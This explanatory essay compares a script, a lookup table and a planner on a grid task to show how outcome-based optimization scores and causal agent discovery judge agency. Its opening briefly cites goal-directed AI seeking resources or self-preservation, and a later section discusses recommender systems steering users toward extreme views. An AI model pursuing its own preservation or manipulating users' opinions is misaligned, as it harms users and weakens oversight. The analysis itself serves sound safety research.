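# Lookup-table policies that hit their targets without adapting: optimization scores, causal agent tests and risk

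## What a lookup-table policy is, and the example used throughout

A lookup-table policy is a list of situations, each paired with an action chosen in advance by a designer, a search program or a training process. The system running the policy finds the current situation in the list and carries out the matching action, roughly as a vending machine does. In the environment it was made for, a good table can reach a narrow target on every run, even one that random behaviour would almost never reach. If the environment changes, the table's actions stay the same, whether or not they still work.

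This combination makes optimization and agency hard to define. One measure of how strongly a system optimizes is how improbable its results are, and a good table scores very well on that. Another is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different consequences, and a table would not. The choice matters for AI safety. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) want a test for agents because systems that competently pursue goals can go wrong outside the conditions their designers anticipated, and may seek resources or their own preservation as a means to other ends.

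### Policies, tables and planners

An environment consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. LaValle (2020), in *Defining a Feedback Plan*, writes this rule as f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the action, and designates some states as the goal. These goal states are the target.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation a system can observe. The definition doesn't specify how the system gets from the situation to the action. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates this with a calculator's square-root key. The calculator could store a table of roots, or it could run a few lines of code that start from a guess and improve it until the error is tiny. Either way, it would display the same digits. In a later edition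 of the chapter, the agent function is the mapping from observations to actions, and the agent program is whatever computes that mapping on a physical machine.

A script is a policy that plays a fixed sequence of actions and ignores what it observes. Engineers call this open-loop control because observations made during the run don't feed back into the actions.

A state table is a lookup table that stores one action for each observed state. The action it selects depends on the current state, but its entries never change. LaValle calls it a feedback plan, a function π : X → U from the set of states X to the set of actions U. One action per state is enough even when the starting state is unknown. Storing a full sequence of actions for every possible start would mostly duplicate entries, since the second action in the sequence from one state is also the first action in the sequence from the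 next state. In *Motivation*, the opening of the same chapter, LaValle explains that engineers include states the plan should never visit because real systems drift from the predicted path, and a plan that covers the unexpected states keeps working when they do. Classical control theory has relied on this for a century, often with models that officially contain no uncertainty.

A planner computes its actions from a description of the environment and the target. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) describes a system that builds a model of the world, copies the model for each available action, simulates each action in its own copy, and performs the one with the best result. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) similarly distinguishes "policy execution" from "policy generation". Foster's example of execution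 is an operator in Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a cluster of machines. The operator compares the observed state of the cluster with the desired state and applies corrections. Like a state table, it acts without supervision and responds to what happens, but a developer fixed its mapping from observations to actions in advance.

### The grid

The example used throughout is a grid with no walls or edges. A piece starts at cell (0,0), where the first number is the column and the second is the row. Each move shifts the piece one cell right, left, up or down (R, L, U or D). It must enter cell (5,5) within 10 moves, and entering that cell ends the run.

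The shortest route takes 10 moves, which leaves none to spare, so the piece must go right five times and up five times, in some order. Of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of ten moves, 252 succeed, or about one in 4,200.

The script plays RRRRRUUUUU.

The state table has 35 rows, one for each cell of the 6 by 6 block between (0,0) and (5,5) except the target. The piece moves right until column 5, then up, so the 30 rows for columns 0 to 4 hold "right" and the five rows for column 5 hold "up". Storing a full route for each of the 35 cells would take 180 moves, which LaValle's argument shows is unnecessary. An undisturbed run from (0,0) uses only 10 rows. The other 25 matter only if something knocks the piece off that path.

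The planner reads the target and the map, which describes what each move does. Before every move, it computes a shortest route to the target from the piece's current position. Several routes tie for shortest, and if the planner breaks ties by going right first, it makes the same moves as the other two.

All three policies always succeed because nothing in the grid is random. An observer could not tell them apart by watching undisturbed runs, no matter how many.

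### State changes and rule changes

Telling the policies apart requires an intervention, which can be either a state change or a rule change. A state change affects one event in one run. For example, a push moves the piece somewhere it would not have been, but every move still has its usual effect and the target stays where it is. A rule change alters how the environment works or what counts as the target. In the causal literature, a state change is an object-level intervention and a rule change is a mechanism intervention. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference with repeated runs. A mechanism intervention holds in every run, so a system that learns from earlier runs has a chance to adjust to it, while an object-level intervention affects a single run after the learning is over.

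Adapting means switching to a different policy because a rule change altered the effects of actions. Coping with a push does not count if the same policy already contained the right response.

The examples below show what each policy does after one state change (a) and two rule changes (b and c). In (b) and (c), the planner has the new rule or the new target.

| Intervention | Script | State table | Planner |
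|---|---|---|---|
| (a) State change: after move 3 a push shifts the piece one cell right | Ends at (6,5), misses | Arrives on move 9 | Arrives on move 9 |
| (b) Rule change: left and right swap | Ends at (−5,5), misses | Steps to (−1,0), where it has no row, and fails | Arrives on move 10 |
| (c) Rule change: the target moves to (5,−5) | Ends at (5,5), misses | Ends at (5,5), misses | Arrives on move 10 |

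In (a), the piece reaches (3,0) after three moves, and the push puts it at (4,0). The script still has two R moves left, so the piece overshoots to column 6 and climbs to (6,5). The state table's entry for (4,0) is "right", so the piece reaches column 5 on move 4 and then goes up five times, finishing one move sooner than it would have without the push.

The result depends on the push as well as on the policy. If the push at the same moment goes up instead, to (3,1), the script's two remaining R moves bring the piece to (5,1), its next four U moves bring it to (5,5) on move 9, and the run ends in success. The script succeeds only because its path happens to cross the target. If the push goes left, all three policies fail, including the planner, because the piece then needs eight moves and only seven remain. The result of a single push is therefore weak evidence about which kind of policy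 is in use.

In (b), the state table presses right at (0,0), the piece goes left, and the table has no entry for the cell where it lands. Even if the table covered every cell of the infinite grid with the same instruction, right until column 5 and then up, the piece would drift further left with each move. The entries are wrong, and none of them depends on what "right" does. The planner with the corrected map computes LLLLLUUUUU and arrives on time. Its program has not changed, but the program now outputs a different rule from cells to moves, and that change is what adapting means.

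The planner needs the new map to succeed in (b); with the old map, it fails just as the table does. It can't press right, notice the mistake and recover, because one step in the wrong direction leaves too few moves to reach the target. It could use what it learned only in a later run. In (c), a planner with the old target walks to (5,5) and stops there, like the script and the state table.

### Where the case comes from

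Philosophers and computer scientists have used tables like this for decades, mostly to argue about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) used one against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. A person can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour, so Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always answers sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

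Such a machine can carry on any conversation of that length. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's machine is much harder to expose than the 35-row table, because Block stipulates a row for everything the judge might type. But it has no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished. Block considers the objection that the machine could not discuss the latest events in the Middle East, and answers that a person can be intelligent and badly informed. The programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe with no news for 25 years, or do the harder job of reprogramming the machine periodically. The example therefore still works as a point about intelligence, though the programmers do any updating.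 *Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, counts against it. The grid gives this reply some support, because behaviour there is enough to expose the script and the state table if the tests include a rule change.

The standard version in computer science is the table-driven agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook, a program that remembers everything it has observed and uses that full history to look up its next action. They list four reasons why the design is doomed. Three concern the size of the table and the time needed to build or learn it. The other is that the calculation of best actions is entirely built in, so if the environment changed unexpectedly, "the agent would be lost". They make the same point with a clock carried from California to Australia. If its maker foresaw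 the trip and built in a mechanism to reset the hands at the right moment, the intelligence would seem to belong to the maker rather than the clock.

Russell and Norvig also describe a dung beetle that behaves like the script. It fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if somebody takes the ball away on the way, it goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds the sphex wasp, which looks more like the state table. The wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check the nest. Each time an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, without revising the plan even after dozens of repetitions. The wasp is best treated only as an illustration, because Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to Henri Fabre in 1879 and calls the anecdote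 old and questionable.

The version closest to the grid comes from *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018). Two programs play tic-tac-toe. One uses the board and the rules to find the best move by minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically until somebody reverses the winning rule, so that three in a row loses. The minimax player still plays optimally, but the table player keeps completing rows and loses to almost anyone. This corresponds to intervention (c) in the grid, a change of target that alters the planner's moves but not the table's.

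Shah is interested in what people mean when they say a system has a goal. Saying this is supposed to predict what the system will do in situations nobody has seen yet, such as a human reaching for the off switch. "It is trying to win" predicts the minimax player's moves under both the old rule and the new one, but it predicts the table's moves only under the old rule. The only description that fits the table under both rules is that it plays the moves listed in its entries, which is uninformative.

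The script, the state table and the planner all get the same score on outcome-based measures of optimization, which count in bits how improbable a result would be under a baseline such as random moves. Of the three, only the planner counts as an agent under causal agent discovery, Kenton and colleagues' procedure for testing whether a policy adapts to rule changes.

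## How outcome scores rate the table

The best-known outcome score comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*. An observer who knows what a capable person or machine wants can predict that the world will end up closer to it than chance would have left it. The score puts a number on how much closer, and one formula serves for any goal. The calculation takes four steps:

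1. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best. Outcomes may tie.
2. Choose a baseline, which gives each outcome a probability on the assumption that no optimizer is at work.
3. Add up the baseline probabilities of the outcome that occurred and of every outcome that ranks equal to it or higher.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of that sum and change its sign.

In symbols, if x is the outcome that occurred and p(y) is the baseline probability of outcome y,

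score(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y),

where the sum runs over every y that ranks at least as high as x. The unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the baseline would do this well half as often. In an example from MacDermott (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight are at least that good. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the interesting results are so improbable. A trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book would be far too few to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

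In the grid, the ordering has two ranks: reaching (5,5) within 10 moves, and everything else. Let the baseline be ten moves, each picked uniformly at random. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences, 252 succeed, so a hit scores

log₂(1,048,576) − log₂(252) = 20 − 7.98 = 12.02 bits.

The script, the state table and the planner hit the target on every undisturbed run, so each scores 12.02. A run that misses scores 0, because every possible outcome is at least as good as a miss and the baseline probabilities add up to 1.

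The zero score for a miss depends on how the outcomes are ranked. If cells are ranked by distance from the target, (5,5), a run that ends two moves short at (4,4) scores about 7.1 bits, because 7,392 of 1,048,576 random runs end at least that close. A hit still scores 12.02 bits, since no outcome ranks above it.

### Why the three policies tie

The formula depends only on an outcome, an ordering and a baseline, not on the policy that produced the outcome or what that policy would have done on a different grid. Other formulas of this kind have the same limitation. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to MacDermott's post, compares four proposals and writes each as a function OP(p, pₐ, u), where p is the default distribution over outcomes, pₐ is the distribution that the chosen action brings about, and u is a utility function, a numerical rating of outcomes. One of them, Scott Garrabrant's,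 scores a system by the smallest change to the default distribution that would have produced a result at least as good. On the undisturbed grid the three policies have the same p, pₐ and u, so any function of these gives them the same value.

Yudkowsky deliberately left internal workings out of his measure. Two days later, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he asked for a definition of intelligence that separates form from function. Knowing that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly doesn't help someone build an aeroplane. A measure of intelligence should also apply to minds that look nothing like human ones.

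He also sketches a version that scores a plan by how rare its expected utility is among all possible plans. In the grid, a plan is a sequence of ten moves, 252 of these sequences work, and the score is again 12.02. The score is the same if the baseline draws whole state tables at random, with a random move in every row. This is because a shortest route never visits a cell twice, so each of the ten rows it uses is a separate random draw.

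Another variant, according to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, is Yudkowsky's proposal to measure intelligence by dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it needs, or by the amount of optimization that went into it beforehand. Dividing by the computation each policy does during a run would rank the script first and the planner last, the reverse of the order a test for adaptation should give. Dividing by earlier optimization raises the question of whether to credit the bits to the table or its maker. Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter.

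A reader named Toby raised another objection, that a task with a higher score can be easier. Toby compared two tasks that each require writing out 10 million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all ones and all zeros. In the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. The first task scores 9,999,999 bits and the second scores fewer, because there are far more than two pleasant songs, yet a few lines of code solve the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for a searcher who could only try random strings and learn whether each one passed. People find it easy because they think of the short program without noticing any effort. By the same reasoning, the 12.02 bits don't include the work of filling in the state table's 35 rows.

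### How the number moves with the baseline

The phrase "no optimizer at work" can be read in several ways. Yudkowsky's original formula counts outcomes, which amounts to picking one at random. MacDermott instead uses a default distribution, which is one's beliefs about what would happen if the system did nothing. The 12.02-bit score uses random actions as its baseline. The table below gives the score of a hit at (5,5) under each baseline.

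| Baseline | Chance of reaching (5,5) | Score of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Random outcome: the 121 cells where a ten-move run can end, all equally likely | 1 in 121 | 6.92 bits |
| Random action: ten moves, each R, L, U or D | 252 in 1,048,576 | 12.02 bits |
| Random action: ten moves, each R or U | 252 in 1,024 | 2.02 bits |
| Default: nobody moves the piece and it stays at (0,0) | 0 | Infinite |
| Default: a bystander would carry the piece to (5,5) anyway | 1 | 0 bits |

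The R-or-U baseline suits an observer who already knows that the target lies up and to the right, and so is not very impressed by a hit. Yudkowsky says people are likewise unimpressed by any solution that comes to them easily, even one that a chimpanzee would have great trouble finding.

An infinite score is a sign that the baseline was too confident. The discussion under MacDermott's post has a more usable example, a robot that tidies a room. If the owner thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. Some commenters disliked that the measure depends on beliefs about something that never happened. The reply was that an experiment could replace those beliefs by setting up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without, and comparing the results.

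That works for a robot, which can be left out of the room. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asks what leaving the optimizer out would mean in general. Its matter might be gone, or present but idle, or the optimizer might never have existed. These options are at least imaginable for an AI in a sealed box, but much harder to picture for evolution or a forest fire. A commenter proposed replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. This separates skill from strength, since a paralysed person's brain signals can be as well chosen as anyone's. Altair objected that random output is often destructive, since a car with random signals on its controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driver stays still. The commenter replied that the jerking car shows how a driver with zero intelligence would behave. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*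 (2024) treats the baseline as a choice and measures every agent against a fixed reference agent, which may be one that does nothing.

The bystander baseline produces the opposite error. The planner still computes a route and the piece follows it, but the score is zero because the piece would have arrived anyway. This baseline is modelled on the Frankfurt cases in moral philosophy, which challenge the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* uses such cases against definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal only if the goal is better achieved with the system than without it.

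Constructing a baseline also requires knowing which part of the world to randomize. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* quotes the essay *Meaning and Agency*, which argues that one must draw a boundary around the agent before one can forget the agent and keep everything else one knows. The essay therefore treats the score as a check to run after finding an agent, and expresses doubt that the score could be used to find one. In the grid, the boundary is already drawn around whatever picks the moves, and all three policies get the same score under any given baseline.

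### Whether a high score is evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer is present, because the score measures how surprising the result would be without one. A commenter compared this to a common mistake with p-values. The inference needs both the chance of doing at least this well without an optimizer and the chance of getting this particular result with one. If any optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a score that high would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

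In the grid, random moves hit the target about once in 4,200 runs and the planner hits it every time, so a single hit favours the planner over chance by about 4,200 to 1. A hit favours the script and the state table over chance by the same odds.

The inference also requires that the observer didn't invent the target after the run. Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* calls it "a bit of a paradox" that the formula returns a number for any ordering. If an observer watches ten random moves and then declares that exact sequence the goal, only one sequence in 1,048,576 matches it, so the run scores 20 bits, more than the planner ever gets.

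Yudkowsky answers that a hypothesis about a system's goal is worth holding only if it shortens the total description of what the system does, counting the description of the goal itself. The hypothesis that a lottery wanted six particular numbers to win is so complicated that it deserves a very low prior probability.

In the grid, spelling out ten moves takes 20 bits, 2 for each move. An observer who describes the moves by their target needs 6.92 bits to pick out the target cell among 121 and 7.98 bits to pick out the route among the 252 shortest ones, for a total of 14.90. On a single run, the target therefore saves about 5 bits. The goal declared afterwards saves nothing, because naming the exact sequence takes all 20 bits.

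The advantage of describing the piece by its target disappears over repeated runs. The piece takes the same route every time, so writing out RRRRRUUUUU once, in 20 bits, describes every run. Naming only the target requires another 7.98 bits per run to specify the route, which brings the total to 22.87 bits after two runs. Yudkowsky's own example is a coin that always lands heads, where adding that the coin wants to land heads predicts nothing new.

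Yudkowsky writes that it is useful to describe a system as having goals when observers can disturb it enough that they lose track of its steps but can still predict where it will end up. Without disturbances, neither the planner nor the script meets this condition. With random pushes that leave enough moves to recover, the state table and the planner would both meet it. If the target moves from run to run and the planner knows where it is, only the planner meets it. Yudkowsky's full test for an optimizer can therefore separate policies that his numerical score cannot, because the test also considers what happens when somebody interferes.

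### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues give an example of accidental success: a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, and so reduces the flow of water as well as any object could. They do not count the rock as an agent, because if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay as it is and the water would run past it. They use the example to criticise a measure by Orseau and colleagues, which looks for behaviour that a goal helps to compress and is based only on what a system actually does. The criticism applies at least as well to outcome scores, which use only the result. If one rock in 4,096 on a hillside would block the pipe, that rock scores 12 bits against a random rock, practically the same as the planner.

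A defender of the score can accept this. The water did stop, and a random rock would rarely have stopped it. The score measures what happened, whether or not anything was aiming at it. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) takes roughly this position and avoids the word "preference" because it suggests an agent with a mind. In one of its examples, probes land all over a planet covered in craters and roll downhill, so they end up clustered at the bottoms of the craters. Ranked by depth, these positions are highly optimized for an observer who didn't know about the craters. For one who did, the result is unsurprising and the score is low.

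If we accept this defence, a high score no longer implies an optimizer. Filan (2018) gives an example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*: a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap or a scrambled one would, but it isn't an optimizer. Filan regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, which no record of results could settle.

Repeated runs separate the rock from the state table. If thousands of rocks have rolled past the pipe, we would expect about one to fit well by chance. The table hits the target on every run, and ten hits in a row have a combined score of 120 bits, which rules out luck. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* distinguishes behaviour that predictions guide towards an outcome from behaviour that some process selected because it achieves the outcome. The planner belongs to the first kind, and a table that a search program kept because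 it worked belongs to the second. Both can be reliable, so repeated scores on one task, which measure only reliability, can't distinguish them.

### Averaging over several targets

In the comments on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one commenter complained that Yudkowsky's measure gives a "brain-dead algorithm" full marks. The reply was that the score applies to a system in a particular setting. A simple algorithm may have great optimization power when left alone and almost none when competent opponents try to stop it. If that is right, the natural remedy is to average the system's scores across several settings.

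Suppose the target is equally likely to be (5,5), (5,−5), (−5,5) or (−5,−5), and the planner learns which before each run. By symmetry, 252 of the 1,048,576 sequences reach each target, so every hit scores 12.02 bits. The planner hits all four targets and averages 12.02 bits. The script and the state table go to (5,5) every time, so they average (12.02 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 3.01 bits.

Yudkowsky's version for plans shows a wider gap between the planner and both the script and the state table. Here a plan consists of four sequences of moves, one for each target. About one random plan in 1,040 hits at least one target, so the script and the state table score 10.02 bits. About one in 300 trillion hits all four, so the planner scores 48.09 bits.

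The average therefore tracks adaptation, provided that the set of environments includes rule changes. A set with only state changes produces a different ranking. For example, the push from the first section, which shifts the piece one cell right after move 3, might happen in half the runs. Random moves succeed twice as often with the push, so a hit in those runs is worth slightly less, 11.02 bits. The script misses whenever the push happens, while the other two policies still hit.

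| Environments, equally likely | Script | State table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target at (5,5), no push | 12.02 | 12.02 | 12.02 |
| Target at (5,5), with and without the push | 6.01 | 11.52 | 11.52 |
| Four targets, no push | 3.01 | 3.01 | 12.02 |

Someone has to choose the set of environments, and the weights matter as much as which environments are in it. If the target is at (5,5) in 99% of runs, the state table averages 11.90 bits and scores almost as well as the planner. There are proposals for a neutral choice. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Commenters under Armstrong's post mention a "canonical set" of environments, which nobody there had specified, and an average over environments that random computer programs generate. That average is precisely defined, but nobody can compute it exactly, and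 it still needs a prior over environments.

Even if everyone accepts the set, the average score doesn't show how a policy gets its results. A wide table with rows for all four targets would score 12.02, the same as the planner. A planner that never learns of the new target would score 3.01, the same as the state table, so the test designer must also decide what each policy knows before the run begins.

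## How causal agent discovery rules the table out

Averaging an outcome score over several targets can separate the planner from the state table, but someone has to choose the targets and their weights. Kenton and colleagues define an agent without scoring outcomes, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They first published the definition in 2022, and it appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

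The definition draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view of agents as systems moved by reasons. A firm sets a price because of how it expects the price to affect its profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge something else. The state table's entry for (0,0) is "right", which leads towards the target, but the entry would still be "right" if moving right led away from the target.

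A system can hit its target on every run without being an agent, because the definition doesn't depend on success. An agent can also miss its target even if it adapts to every change.

### The mouse and the cheese

Causal graphs make the definition testable by experiment. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow, or edge, from A to B if changing A while everything else stays fixed changes B.

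Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The graph is D → X → U.

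A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70, and a mouse that goes left gets it with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. But a clockwork mouse that always ran right would have the same graph and the same results.

To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each node, which sets how that node depends on its inputs. The mechanisms are the iciness p for X, the cheese distribution q for U, and the mouse's policy for D. Causal modelers usually assume that mechanisms don't influence one another. For example, the law that makes air colder at higher altitudes is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Agents break this assumption because an agent's policy depends on how its actions lead to what it wants.

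The advantage of going right over going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), or 0.4 with the numbers above. If q drops to 0.1, the advantage becomes −0.4, and a mouse that learns of the change goes left. The same happens if only p drops, to 0.25, because the mouse then usually slides the wrong way. If both drop, going right is better again. The clockwork mouse runs right in all four cases.

### The procedure

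The procedure starts from experiments and ends with a graph in which some variables carry the label "decision" and others the label "utility". Its steps are:

1. Pick two variables, W and V, and hold all the others fixed. Set W to one value and then to another. If V's distribution changes, draw an edge from W to V. Do this for every pair, mechanisms included.
2. For each edge from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, cut W off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds, mark the edge as terminal.
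3. Undo that cut, and cut V off from everything it affects. If V's mechanism still responds, remove the mark.
4. Label V a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal edge, and label W a utility if its mechanism sends one. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

Cutting A off from B means changing B's mechanism so that B no longer depends on A. Setting p = 0.5 cuts the mouse's choice off from its position, since the mouse is then equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses. Setting q = 0.5 cuts its position off from whether it gets the cheese, since the cheese is then equally likely to be on either side.

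The mouse's policy responds to both p and q, so step 1 draws an edge from each into it. The edge from q gets a mark in step 2 because U affects nothing, so there is nothing to cut. In step 3, with p = 0.5, the mouse's choice makes no difference. A mouse that always settles ties the same way then ignores q, so the mark stays. The edge from p never gets a mark because, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, the mouse stops adapting its choice to the ice once its position has no bearing on the cheese. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U its utility. X is neither, because the mouse cares about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

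Step 3 guards against policies that change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose the technician who moves the target in the grid also accidentally alters the script's memory, so that the script plays different moves. The policy changes when the target changes, but Step 3 removes the mark because the policy would change in the same way even if no move had any effect on the piece.

### The three policies on the grid

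The grid's ordinary variables are the ten moves, the position after each move, and whether the piece enters the target in time. The three mechanisms that matter here are the policy, the map (what each move does) and the target (which cell counts).

The script and the state table differ only in the edges among the ordinary variables. If we place the piece at (4,0) before some move, then repeat the run with the piece at (5,0) at the same moment, the state table plays right in one run and up in the other, so the procedure draws an edge from position to move. The script plays the next move in its sequence in both runs, so the procedure draws no such edge.

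Changing the rules alters neither policy, because the state table keeps its 35 rows and the script keeps its ten moves. The procedure therefore draws no edge into the policy from the map or the target. With nothing to mark as terminal, it finds no decision, utility or agent. Kenton and colleagues include a similar case, in which X causes Y, Y causes Z and no mechanism responds to any other, and their algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph.

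The test should compare policies rather than runs. When left and right swap, the state table stops after one move instead of its usual ten, and an observer who recorded only the moves might take this for adaptation. Step 1 avoids this mistake by holding the position fixed, and the table's entry for any given cell is the same as before the swap.

The state table's success after a push isn't evidence of agency. A push changes the state after the policy is settled, so it only determines which row the table uses. The table gets feedback about where the piece is but none about whether "right" still moves it right. The planner's recovery isn't evidence of agency either, because its policy for (4,0) was already "right" before the push.

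Rule changes do alter the planner's policy, provided the planner receives the new map or the new target. So there are edges into its policy from both the map and the target.

The cuts work as they do for the mouse. If no move has any effect, no route exists and the planner falls back on pressing R whatever the target is. Its policy no longer responds to the target, and the edge from the target keeps its mark. If instead no cell counts as a target, the planner presses R whatever the map is, so the edge from the map never gets a mark. The procedure labels the moves as decisions and reaching the target as their utility.

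A planner that receives new maps but never new targets gives a different graph. It keeps computing routes to (5,5), so its policy responds to the map but not to the target. Even if no cell counts as a target, it still changes its moves when left and right are swapped, so the edge from the map is terminal. The procedure therefore labels it an agent whose utility is the piece's position, not whether the run counts as a success.

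| Policy | Does position affect the next move? | Does the map affect the policy? | Does the target affect the policy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | No | No | No | No agent |
| State table | Yes | No | No | No agent |
| Planner with new maps and new targets | Yes | Yes | Yes, terminal | Agent; its utility is reaching the target |
| Planner with new maps only | Yes | Yes, terminal | No | Agent; its utility is the position |

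Kenton and colleagues use the same reasoning to check a safety proposal for systems that recommend content. Such a system might nudge people towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier paper suggested rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. Using a causal graph without mechanisms, it concluded that the system would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that companies usually build the user model from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, both the model and the system's policy would be different. The system therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people, which they take as a sign that it influences people in a goal-directed way.

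### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true graph, including which utilities go with which decisions, under five assumptions.

The most demanding assumption is that every agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in every situation and after every rule change. The proof shows why this is needed. Suppose a decision D has a utility U further along the graph, and the mechanisms in between make U equal 1 if D is 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses 1. If the last mechanism is reversed, the agent chooses something else, so there is an edge. If D is cut off from its effects, every policy is equally good, so the agent has no reason to switch and the edge is terminal.

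This assumption also requires that the system can find out about each change. An experimenter can tell a person about a change, but a mouse has to learn of it over repeated runs, so the experimenter records the mouse's choices only after its behaviour has settled. If the planner receives neither new maps nor new targets, its policy never changes and the procedure finds no agent, even though its program is the same as before.

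The procedure checks only whether a policy changes, not whether it improves. A planner that always headed for the cell opposite the target would have the same edges as the ordinary planner, so the procedure would label it an agent with the target as its utility. The theorem excludes such a planner by assuming optimal choice, but none of the four steps would detect it.

The method also assumes that an agent breaks ties in a fixed order. Suppose the planner kept pressing right for a target at (5,5) and left for one at (−5,5) even when no move had any effect. Its policy would still respond to the target, so step 3 would remove the mark and the planner would no longer count as an agent. People do something similar when they keep pressing the button of a broken lift.

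The experimenter must also be able to set every mechanism to any deterministic function of its inputs. On the 6 by 6 block alone, the 36 cells and four moves make 144 combinations, and a map could send each of them to any of the 36 cells, which gives 36¹⁴⁴ maps, or about 10²²⁴. The proof uses only a few such settings, and a single change of policy is enough to draw an edge. Showing that an edge is absent is much harder, because an untested map might change the policy. For the script and the state table, the experimenter can read the program instead. Neither one takes the map or the target as input, so no setting of the map or target can change the policy. An experimenter who can't read the program can only say that the policy hasn't changed so far.

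The remaining two assumptions are that only the mechanisms of decisions receive terminal edges, and that the decisions and utilities of different agents form separate clusters in the graph. Kenton and colleagues show that the procedure can miscount agents when the clusters overlap. If a person and a robot share the same utility, it merges them into a single agent. If two agents each affect only the other's utility, it can miss one of them.

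### Which variables count as mechanisms

The procedure needs to know in advance which variables are mechanisms, and the definition doesn't settle this. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make this their leading objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and two of them, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, also worked on *Discovering Agents*. The example in the 2024 paper is a mouse that sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and runs towards it. One graph treats the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes. Another treats it as a mechanism that fixes which move leads to the cheese. Both graphs have the same causal structure, but the procedure finds an agent only in the second. Physical systems don't come divided into the two kinds of variable. Ryan Carey similarly writes, in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' AI Alignment Forum post, that the idea works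 well on models that come neatly divided that way.

The objection applies to the planner. Suppose a screen shows it the target's location before each run. If the location is treated as a mechanism, moving the target changes how the planner maps cells to moves, so the planner counts as an agent. If the location is treated as an ordinary variable, the planner has a single rule that maps the cell and the displayed location to a move, and moving the target doesn't change that rule. To find an agent, the experimenter would have to change something else, such as whether the piece must reach the displayed cell or its mirror image.

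Relabelling doesn't so easily make the state table an agent. If the starting cell is part of the map and the policy is the sequence of moves the system plays, the table seems to adapt, because it plays RRRRRUUUUU from (0,0) and UUUUU from (5,0). But when moves have no effect, it still repeatedly presses right at (0,0) and up at (5,0). It responds to the starting cell even when there is nothing to gain, so step 3 removes the mark and the table still isn't an agent.

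An appendix to *Discovering Agents* offers a partial reply by deriving the mechanisms from repeated play. A program repeatedly chooses between slot machines and learns from the payouts, so its policy in round 2 depends on its round 1 choice and payout. If we drop these from the graph, an edge runs directly from the payout mechanism to the round 2 policy. Merging the two rounds leaves one payout mechanism, one policy and a terminal edge between them. The mechanisms are whatever stays the same from round to round, and the experimenter doesn't need to label anything by hand.

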